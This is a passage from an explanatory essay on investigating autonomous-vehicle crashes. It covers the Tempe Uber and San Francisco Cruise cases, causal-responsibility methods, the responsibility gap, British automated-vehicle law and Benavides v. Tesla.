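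The legal minimum therefore tends to show who was driving but may not show why the vehicle acted as it did. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. If the car had carried only a DSSAD, a reader of the log might have concluded that a human was driving when the car hit her. The log would not have recorded that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

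### The ethical black box

In 2017 the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a robot's equivalent of a flight data recorder. Besides the usual data, it would store the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the component that does its ethical reasoning. An investigator could trace those states through the moments before an accident to find out why the robot made the wrong decision. This would help establish who is accountable and how to correct the robot.

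*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records what a robot senses, decides and does, so that people can investigate near misses as well as accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the investigation process on a staged accident. Volunteers played the injured person and the witnesses, and others interviewed them and compared their statements with the recorder's data to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

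The draft standard is for social robots, and the proposal only partly suits cars. An end-to-end driving network has no separate component that reasons about ethics, and a recording of its internal numbers would mean little to anyone. Investigators would learn more by rerunning an exact copy of the network on the stored sensor data.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

Investigators first preserve the data, before anyone updates the software or drives the car again. In Tempe, Uber gave NTSB its records of the whole trip and played back what the sensors had registered. NTSB compared the recorded speeds and movements with data from Volvo's built-in modules, and the two sources agreed.

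The next step is to build a timeline. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane at night. The pedestrian was crossing from the left, at a point with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
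| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop. But whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would generally keep to their lanes. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

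When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The software gave the driver no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

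The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before the impact. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes.

A recording can also make a crash look harder to avoid than it was. In the car's video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. When police later repeated the scene at the same hour, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

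### Replaying the crash

With a timeline, investigators can replay the crash in simulation and change one factor at a time. In the Tempe crash, one factor to test was the Volvo's own emergency braking. It was off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its emergency braking switched on, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This result may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed for the system's pedestrian function. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, the Volvo either avoided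 the dummy or slowed significantly.

When Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The replay doesn't show which flaw was decisive, because Uber had changed several things at once, including how the software tracked reclassified objects and whether it allowed for jaywalking.

The table gives rough estimates, calculated from NTSB's figures, of the effect of changing each factor separately. When the software predicted the collision, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 m/s³). The estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly and that the software applies them even if braking can only make the impact less severe.

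| What the car does 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What it did | 39 mph |
| Brakes at once, within both limits | 35 mph |
| Brakes at once, with no limit on build-up | 18 mph |
| Brakes at once, as hard as the road surface allows | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more than the one-second suppression, though the suppression looks like the worst flaw. Removing the suppression alone would have made little difference, because the limit would still have prevented the car from braking hard until it had almost reached her.

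### What counts as a cause

The usual test for whether something caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose a taxi's planner misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle and triggers hard braking, and a van hits the taxi from behind. If the planner had not triggered the braking, a separate collision-avoidance system would have reacted to the same shadow and braked a moment later. The van would have hit the taxi anyway, so by the usual test the planner's error did not cause the crash, which seems wrong.

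The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that deals with such cases. In simplified form, a factor is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor was present and the harm happened.
2. Investigators can set some of the other factors, either as they were or differently, so that the harm happens with this factor and doesn't happen without it.
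3. The stated cause contains nothing superfluous. If the planner's error is enough, then "the planner's error and the rain" is not a cause.

In the example, the collision-avoidance system did not order braking. If investigators hold that fixed and remove the planner's order, the taxi drives on and the van doesn't hit it. The planner's error was therefore an actual cause. The full definition restricts which settings investigators may use, because otherwise they could invent a situation in which almost anything changed the outcome.

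Some factors matter only in combination with others. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 to measure this with a degree of responsibility:

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other factors that would have had to be different for the factor in question to decide the outcome. Suppose a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors report a pedestrian, and none does. The camera's failure made no difference by itself, since a single report would not have been enough. It would have made a difference if one other sensor had worked, so $k = 1$ and the camera's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The lidar and the radar each have the same degree. The three degrees add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of the blame, and "responsibility" has no moral meaning here.

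In the Tempe calculation, the car stops in time only if three of Uber's settings change together: the one-second suppression of braking, the limit on how quickly braking builds up, and the limit on braking force. For each setting, two others must also change, so $k = 2$ and its degree of responsibility is 1/3. The driver's inattention has a degree of 1 if an attentive driver would have avoided the crash with everything else unchanged. Switching off the Volvo's emergency braking also has a degree of 1 in the 17 simulated versions in which that braking would have saved the pedestrian.

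### The King's College algorithm

A person can check three settings by hand, but $n$ factors that are each present or absent give $2^n$ combinations. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), including Chockler, use degrees of responsibility to shorten the search. They tested their algorithm on a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. Given a crash, the algorithm looks for the smallest group of obstacles that would reproduce it on an otherwise empty track.

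The algorithm first removes obstacles at random and reruns the drive, usually a few hundred times. An obstacle gets a high score if removing it, alone or with few others, changes the outcome. The algorithm then adds obstacles to an empty track in order of score until the crash happens again. It can also check whether a subset of those obstacles is enough to cause the crash. It considers only obstacles that the car had observed. It counts a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle, because otherwise a car that missed one obstacle and hit the next would count as having repeated its crash.

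The researchers used 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulated drives the search needed, including 200 for scoring.

| Obstacles on the track | Trying every combination | Guided search | Guided search with the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 205 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 206 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 207 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 207 | 399 |

With the final check, the algorithm found a smallest group every time, typically two or three obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues conclude that this version needs less effort than trying every combination, but at this setting that is true only for 12 or 15 obstacles. With 6 or 9, the scoring takes more effort than it saves. Without the final check, the search is faster, but the groups are more than twice as large.

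Knowing how to reproduce a crash doesn't tell engineers how to prevent it. In a follow-up from October, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6, so removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it. Removing both 1 and 3 does. The researchers therefore adapted the algorithm to search for the smallest group of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. With 15 to 19 obstacles, it needed 22% to 78% fewer drives than an exhaustive search in the original simulator. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, it needed only 5% to 28% fewer drives.

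The algorithm would be harder to apply on real streets. The simulated obstacles don't move, and the researchers can delete any of them without affecting the rest. On a road, a parked van hides a pedestrian and an opening car door makes a cyclist swerve, so removing one thing changes what the others do. The algorithm also explains a crash by the car's surroundings, not by faults in its software. In Tempe it could have established whether the bicycle made a difference, but not that the software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions. The title of King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise now we know why they crash* greatly overstates what the algorithm can explain.

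The algorithm only has to run the driving software, so investigators could use it on a system whose maker refuses to reveal the code.

### Who the Tempe inquiries held responsible

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

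This ranking is a judgement about which failure matters most. It doesn't follow from the replays, in which the Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented the crash, as an attentive driver would. It also fits awkwardly with the NTSB's conclusion that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had made the driver's job harder by reducing the crew of each test car from two people to one in autumn 2017. It filmed its drivers but rarely watched the recordings, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers regularly met jaywalking pedestrians, yet nobody had programmed the software to expect them.

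Only the driver faced criminal charges. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that the Yavapai County Attorney announced no criminal charges. That decision, from March 2019, concerned Uber. In 2020 prosecutors in another county charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family less than two weeks after the crash.

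### The Cruise dragging

Uber gave investigators its data. After the San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023, Cruise also had the data it needed but left the worst part out of its reports.

According to KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024), a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. The car ran over her and stopped. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that the car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and that the car failed to detect her underneath it. It therefore pulled over, which might have been reasonable after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. This could look like correct behaviour in a DSSAD log, which would show a collision followed by a minimal risk manoeuvre.

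The causes also differ between the two harms. The misclassification happened after the car ran over the woman, so it can't have caused that harm. But if the software had recognised that the car had hit a pedestrian, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. The hit-and-run driver was a cause of both harms, since without that first collision the woman would not have been under the car.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that in a video call with NHTSA the next morning, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the report had to cover events after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video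 the same day, but it didn't correct that report, and it filed another ten days after the crash without correcting its description.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if the company breaks the agreement. The charge concerned the false report rather than the driving. Cruise had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission for failing to disclose information. Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* reports that the injured woman reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with Cruise's owner, General Motors. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December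 2024.

NHTSA had the video within a day, but regulators who receive hours of recordings rely on the written account to know where to look. A duty to hand over data therefore works only alongside a duty to describe the data truthfully.

### Investigation without blame

NTSB doesn't assign fault. Its investigations have no opposing parties, and American law bars lawyers from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. As in aviation, the reasoning is that people will say more to investigators who aren't building a case against them. NTSB can't enforce its conclusions, though. After Tempe, it recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and that Arizona examine companies' safety plans before allowing tests.

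The statutory inspectors planned under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will work in a similar way, looking for causes without establishing blame or liability.

Police investigate whether anyone committed a crime, and they can often obtain evidence that a company doesn't hold. In Tempe, they got the safety driver's streaming records from the streaming companies, and NTSB then used those records too. In a civil case, each side gathers evidence to establish whether anyone owes compensation. Regulators look for faults that affect a whole fleet. NHTSA, for example, spent 14 months investigating Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles or had apparently broken traffic laws. It closed the inquiry in July 2025, after Waymo had recalled its software.

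These inquiries can obstruct one another. A safety driver who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to say little to a no-blame inspector. An injured cyclist who can't use the inspector's conclusions in court may have to pay an expert to repeat the work. Protecting witness statements is probably worth this expense because it encourages witnesses to be candid. That reason doesn't apply to the vehicle's logs, which contain the same data whoever reads them later.

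### Disputes over the data

The manufacturer usually holds the evidence about a vehicle's failure, and can object to sharing it because the logs reveal how its software works and contain images of bystanders. Sometimes the parties disagree about whether the data exist. In the Florida lawsuit over the death of Naibel Benavides, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find.

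Courts then have to decide how far to believe the data. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical collision to examine how proposed transparency rules for AI would fit the rules of evidence in British courts. Courts in England presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. This is a difficulty after a crash, because the parties may be disputing exactly that, and the injured person is the one least able to examine the computer. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases.

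Access to the logs is also not enough if only the company can replay them. *Waymo's London entry and the Santa Monica child collision*, a note for insurers by the British law firm Weightmans, discusses the American investigation of the Waymo that hit a child in January 2026. To test Waymo's claim that a human driver would have hit her harder, investigators would need to change the assumptions in the company's model themselves, for example by assuming that the human driver would slow down on seeing a school.

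A company could give investigators a sealed copy of the software version involved, which they could run but not read. This would protect most trade secrets while letting them replay a crash and vary its circumstances, as the King's College researchers do. The investigators would also need the sensor data and a simulator they had checked against real drives.

Somebody also has to keep the logs and a working copy of the software long enough for legal proceedings to finish. The Tempe driver's case took more than five years to reach a guilty plea, and by then Uber had sold its self-driving division. A rule about access to data therefore needs to specify who keeps them when the company that made them no longer runs vehicles.

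## Who answers for the harm

Complete logs can show what a vehicle did and perhaps why, but not who should answer for it. The word "responsible" has at least four meanings, and after a crash each may apply to someone different.

### Cause, blame, accountability and payment

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cyclist and breaks her leg, because its network failed to detect her against the low sun.

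Whatever brought about the injury is causally responsible for it. The network's error was one cause, and a van in the cycle lane that made the cyclist swerve may have been another. A cause doesn't have to be a person, and a person can cause harm without doing anything wrong.

Blame is a moral judgement that somebody acted badly. A manager might deserve it if she had read test reports of the software failing to detect cyclists in low sun and released it anyway. Criminal punishment usually requires this kind of blame.

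Accountability is a duty to explain what happened and to face the consequences. The taxi company might have to explain the error to a regulator and might lose its permit, even if none of its staff deserves blame.

Liability to pay is a legal duty to compensate. An insurer can owe the cyclist money even if it did not cause the collision or do anything wrong.

"Nobody is responsible" might therefore mean only that nobody deserves blame. In that case, a regulator could still suspend the company and an insurer could still pay. The case for the three requirements includes the premise that someone must answer for harm, and this premise is mainly about accountability.

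### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) restate his reasoning in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*. It can be applied to road vehicles.

1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if they had control over it and knew enough to foresee what it might do.
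2. A learning machine gets its behaviour from examples and experience, so its makers and users may be unable to control or foresee a particular act.
3. The machine can't take the blame itself, because it doesn't understand that harming people is wrong.
4. When such an act harms somebody, there may therefore be no one to blame.

In the cyclist's case, the programmers wrote no rule about low sun, the passenger had no controls, and the remote worker never received a request for help. If the managers had seen only good test results, they too can truthfully say that they didn't foresee the harm.

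Matthias wrote about machines that learn while in use, so his argument assumes that makers have less control than they do over centrally retrained driving networks. But Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that a gap can also come from opacity and complexity, which a network has even when it no longer learns. They also described three gaps besides the one in blame: people may become less able to explain their own actions to each other, citizens may be unable to get an explanation for a public agency's decision, and the people who design or use a system may not recognise their obligations or care about them. This last gap exists before anyone is hurt. If the perception team and the team that defines the ODD each think the other is responsible for low sun, nobody will test for it.

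The argument depends on what a person has to foresee. If the manager must have foreseen that this taxi would fail to detect this cyclist, she isn't to blame, but by that standard neither is a drunk driver, who doesn't know whom he will hit. If she only has to foresee that the software will sometimes fail to detect a cyclist, she almost certainly did, because no developer believes that its perception software never fails. People normally judge one another by this broader standard, and under it the second premise is false for many crashes. But such foresight can't be enough for blame, or every maker would be to blame for every crash, even a maker whose cars are far safer than human drivers. The manager must also have acted wrongly given what she foresaw.

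### Four replies

A common reply is that the fault lies in the decision to deploy the vehicle. A company that knows its taxis miss cyclists in low sun is reckless if it runs them at sunset. If it doesn't know because it never tested at sunset, it is negligent. This reasoning covers many real cases, including the Tempe crash, in which Uber had not programmed its software to expect jaywalkers. But if a company tested thoroughly, kept its taxis within their domain and one still hit someone through bad luck, nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame when a healthy driver faints without warning and hits a cyclist.

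Another reply is that many people share the responsibility. Some labelled the training images, others set the threshold for braking, and a manager chose the release date. Perhaps none of them did enough to deserve blame individually, but the organisation did, much as people may blame a hospital for a series of small errors. But small faults don't have to add up to a large one, and people who each feel only slightly to blame may do nothing about it. The reply works better for accountability, because a company can answer to a regulator as a single body, and a senior person can answer for a whole organisation, as a commander may for subordinates.

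A third group of philosophers and engineers wants to prevent the gap through meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anyone. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and that they may have to answer for its behaviour. This person could be a designer or someone in a control room rather than the driver.

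A company could name someone who meets the tracing condition only on paper. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated vehicle. A driver who needs 20 seconds and gets 5 has a duty to prevent the crash but can't, so blaming that driver would only hide the gap in responsibility.

The remaining reply is to accept that no one is to blame for some harms and compensate the victims anyway. Someone may have a duty to pay because they caused the harm, benefited from the vehicle or agreed in advance to pay. The argument from benefit is flawed because, if the vehicles reduce injuries, everyone on the road benefits, not just the company. Agreement in advance avoids this problem, and a company that takes out insurance as a condition of its licence has in effect agreed to pay.

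Compensating a cyclist hit by an autonomous taxi does not settle whether she was wronged or merely unlucky. A careless driver who hits her violates her right not to be injured, whereas lightning does not. The taxi's network has no duties, so it can't violate a right in the usual way, but calling the injury "bad luck" also seems wrong when people chose to put the machine on the road. Besides compensation, she could reasonably expect an explanation, an apology and a correction to the software. A company can provide all of these even if no one was at fault.

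### Reducing harm or doing justice to victims

Some philosophers are less concerned about the existence of a gap than about a possible conflict between reducing harm and doing justice to those who suffer it.

Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year and a court can find someone to punish for every death. Driverless vehicles would kill 20, and nobody would be to blame for 5 of those deaths. Keeping the human drivers would mean accepting 80 more deaths a year so that someone could be punished for every death. This seems perverse, since punishing the people who cause deaths matters only because the victims matter.

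If each kind of driver killed 100 people, though, the kind whose victims could get justice would be better. Justice for victims must therefore have some weight, and the difficult cases are those where the death tolls are close, such as 100 and 97. The argument does not determine how many additional deaths, if any, justice is worth.

The vehicles would also kill different people than human drivers do. The 80 people saved would never know it, while someone who died because a driverless taxi failed in low sun might have been safe with a human driver. The lower total would not comfort that person's family. Their loss is a good reason to compensate them generously, but not to prefer more deaths overall.

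The conflict is probably milder on the road than the example suggests, because lawmakers can decide before a crash who will pay and who will be accountable. They can't make anyone deserve punishment when nobody acted badly, but victims probably don't lose much by this.

### How British law assigns responsibility

British law separates payment from accountability and deals with each in its own Act.

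Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer must compensate people for harm caused by an automated vehicle, without anyone having to prove carelessness. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, lists four conditions for payment: the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, the accident happened on a road or in a public place in Great Britain, the vehicle was insured, and someone suffered damage as a result. The payment is smaller if the injured person was partly at fault.

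The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer. The cyclist gets her compensation without having to argue about the software herself, which is left to two companies with lawyers and engineers. There are exceptions for people who cause their own accidents. For example, the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when that wasn't appropriate.

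The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, most of which isn't yet in force, is mainly about accountability. It makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives, so the government can fine that company if the vehicle keeps running red lights.

A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. They still have to make sure it is insured and roadworthy, and take over if it issues a transition demand, a warning that they must resume driving. If they don't respond in time, the immunity ends.

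It is hard to say how much time people need to take over driving. In the responses collected in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), 28 organisations and individuals raised concerns about this. The commissions had suggested at least ten seconds without proposing an exact minimum. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, thought ten seconds was too short for anyone who wasn't already watching the road to some extent. If so, a short transition period would make people answerable for driving they had no real chance to control.

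The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the government or to provide safety information that is false or misleading. If the taxi company knew from its tests that the cars missed cyclists in low sun and left this out of its application, it could be prosecuted. The offence is more serious if the concealed problem leads to a death or serious injury, and a person the company nominated as responsible for the information can also be guilty. These offences are meant for conduct like Cruise's incomplete report about the dragging in San Francisco.

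The Act has no equivalent of dangerous driving for a company whose vehicle drives badly. If a taxi kills a cyclist and the company was honest about its tests, there may be nobody to prosecute unless its management was negligent enough for corporate manslaughter. Parliament has in effect accepted a gap in blame and provided for payment and accountability instead. Concentrating punishment on dishonesty fits Matthias's first premise, because a company can control what it tells the regulator even though it can't control everything its network does.

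### A London robotaxi with a safety driver

On 3 September 2026 Uber began offering rides in London in cars driven by software from the British company Wayve, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. It isn't clear that the insurer's automatic duty to pay applies to these cars.

The 2018 Act treats a vehicle as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A safety driver's job is to monitor the vehicle. Anthony Gold concludes that this would appear to exclude strict liability altogether, but adds that the answer depends on the vehicle's operating mode and the driver's duties, not just on whether somebody is in the seat.

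Strict liability probably doesn't apply when the company has put a safety driver in the car to monitor it and no authority has yet decided that the car is safe without one. A lawyer for an injured cyclist could argue that the driver is merely a precaution and that the car could manage alone, but in these circumstances it is hard to deny that the car "needs to be monitored". The Law Commissions proposed the same dividing line for self-driving vehicles, and 50 of the 84 respondents agreed outright. Several respondents pointed out that it matched the 2018 Act. The Act in its original form also covers only vehicles that the Secretary of State has listed as capable of safely driving themselves, so an unlisted car falls outside it whatever the safety driver does.

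Suppose an autonomous car with a safety driver swerves into a cyclist. If the driver had three seconds to react but was looking out of the side window, the cyclist can claim against the driver for negligence, and the motor insurer will pay. If the car swerved half a second before the impact, even a careful driver could not have stopped it, so that claim would fail. The cyclist would then need the car's logs, and probably an expert, to show that the software was defective or that a company had been negligent. Lawyers disagree about whether software alone counts as a product under Britain's product liability law of 1987.

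If an authorised car with nobody at the wheel had swerved in the same way, the insurer would have to pay in both cases. The safety driver makes the cyclist safer but may leave her with a weaker claim if she is hurt. Uber, Wayve and their insurers could correct this by agreeing to pay as though the 2018 Act applied, and the government could require this agreement for future trials.

### Benavides v. Tesla

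In the United States, an injured person generally has to prove that a driver was negligent or a product was defective. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how this works when a driver and a machine both contribute to a death. The case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that does not make a car autonomous, so the man behind the wheel remained the driver.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a largely unlit two-lane road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides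 Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes.

McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before the trial. The jury heard their claims that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings.

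The plaintiffs argued that the design lacked geofencing to stop Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't meant for, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports the theory that the warnings were inadequate because drivers could not easily access them.

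Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted that he would have seen the junction if he had looked up, and that he knew watching the road was his job. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that no car at that time could have prevented the consequences of such reckless driving. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and that drivers without it also run the stop sign at that junction and crash.

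This last point is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. Investigators can replay a crash with different software, but they cannot use a replay to show whether McGee would have bent down for his phone if he had been steering. The plaintiffs' best evidence was his history. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park, and setting off again with Autopilot on. Tesla had recorded this but had not significantly restricted his use of the feature.

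In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* lists the other amounts as $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla's total was about $243 million.

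### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without the best record of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the car sent a "collision snapshot", including what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers within moments of the impact, then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company probably deleted the server copy later. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted.

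In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the memory. The resulting video showed the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from impact. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 157 feet to stop from that speed, so instant hard braking on the first detection might just have avoided the crash, though any delay in the brakes would have used up the margin.

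The plaintiffs said the video showed the car failing to warn McGee, while Tesla said it showed he would have had time to react if he had been watching. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovery. Tesla now argues that the dispute over the data prejudiced the jury and was irrelevant to the crash. The dispute may well have influenced the jury, but Tesla could have avoided it by finding the snapshot on its own servers in 2019.

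### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). As of 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the judgment could still change.

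The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Tesla says Florida law limits them to three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeal court ruled out punitive damages in 2025. Tesla calls the records in the two cases materially identical.

If the car had been a driverless taxi, no driver would have borne two-thirds of the fault, as McGee did. The plaintiffs could not have argued that Autopilot had made a driver complacent, but they would hardly have needed to, because passengers and bystanders expect a driverless taxi to stop at a stop sign.

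### Foresight, explanation and approval

Each of the three requirements affects who has to answer, though not always in the way its supporters might expect.

Predictability can establish that a maker could foresee harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, sets out the two tests Florida's courts use for a defective design. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks. Neither test requires the maker to have foreseen the particular crash. McGee's 23 strikeouts were evidence that Tesla could foresee inattention. Similarly, a stable failure rate in a fleet of taxis would show that their maker could foresee more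 failures.

A maker can't escape liability by building an unpredictable vehicle, because releasing such a vehicle is itself a foreseeable risk. But a well-known fault might count against the victim. If local cyclists know that a delivery vehicle never gives way when it turns right, its insurer could argue that a cyclist who rode up beside it was partly to blame. A court should be reluctant to accept that argument, since doing so would reward the maker for leaving the fault in place long enough for people to learn about it.

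Compensation often doesn't require an explanation, and under the 2018 Act the cyclist needs none. If the insurer then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, the manufacturer will insist on one. Even in *Benavides*, where the plaintiffs had to prove a defect, the video showed what the car had detected and where it planned to go, but not how the software had chosen that path. Accountability does require an explanation, because a company that can't explain a failure can't give a proper account of it or convince a regulator that it won't happen again.

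Approval can either reduce or increase a maker's liability. No authority had approved Autopilot for any kind of road, so Tesla relied on having met industry standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that under Florida law, meeting those standards rules out punitive damages. If the appeal court agrees, compliance will give partial protection, although the jury still found a defect.

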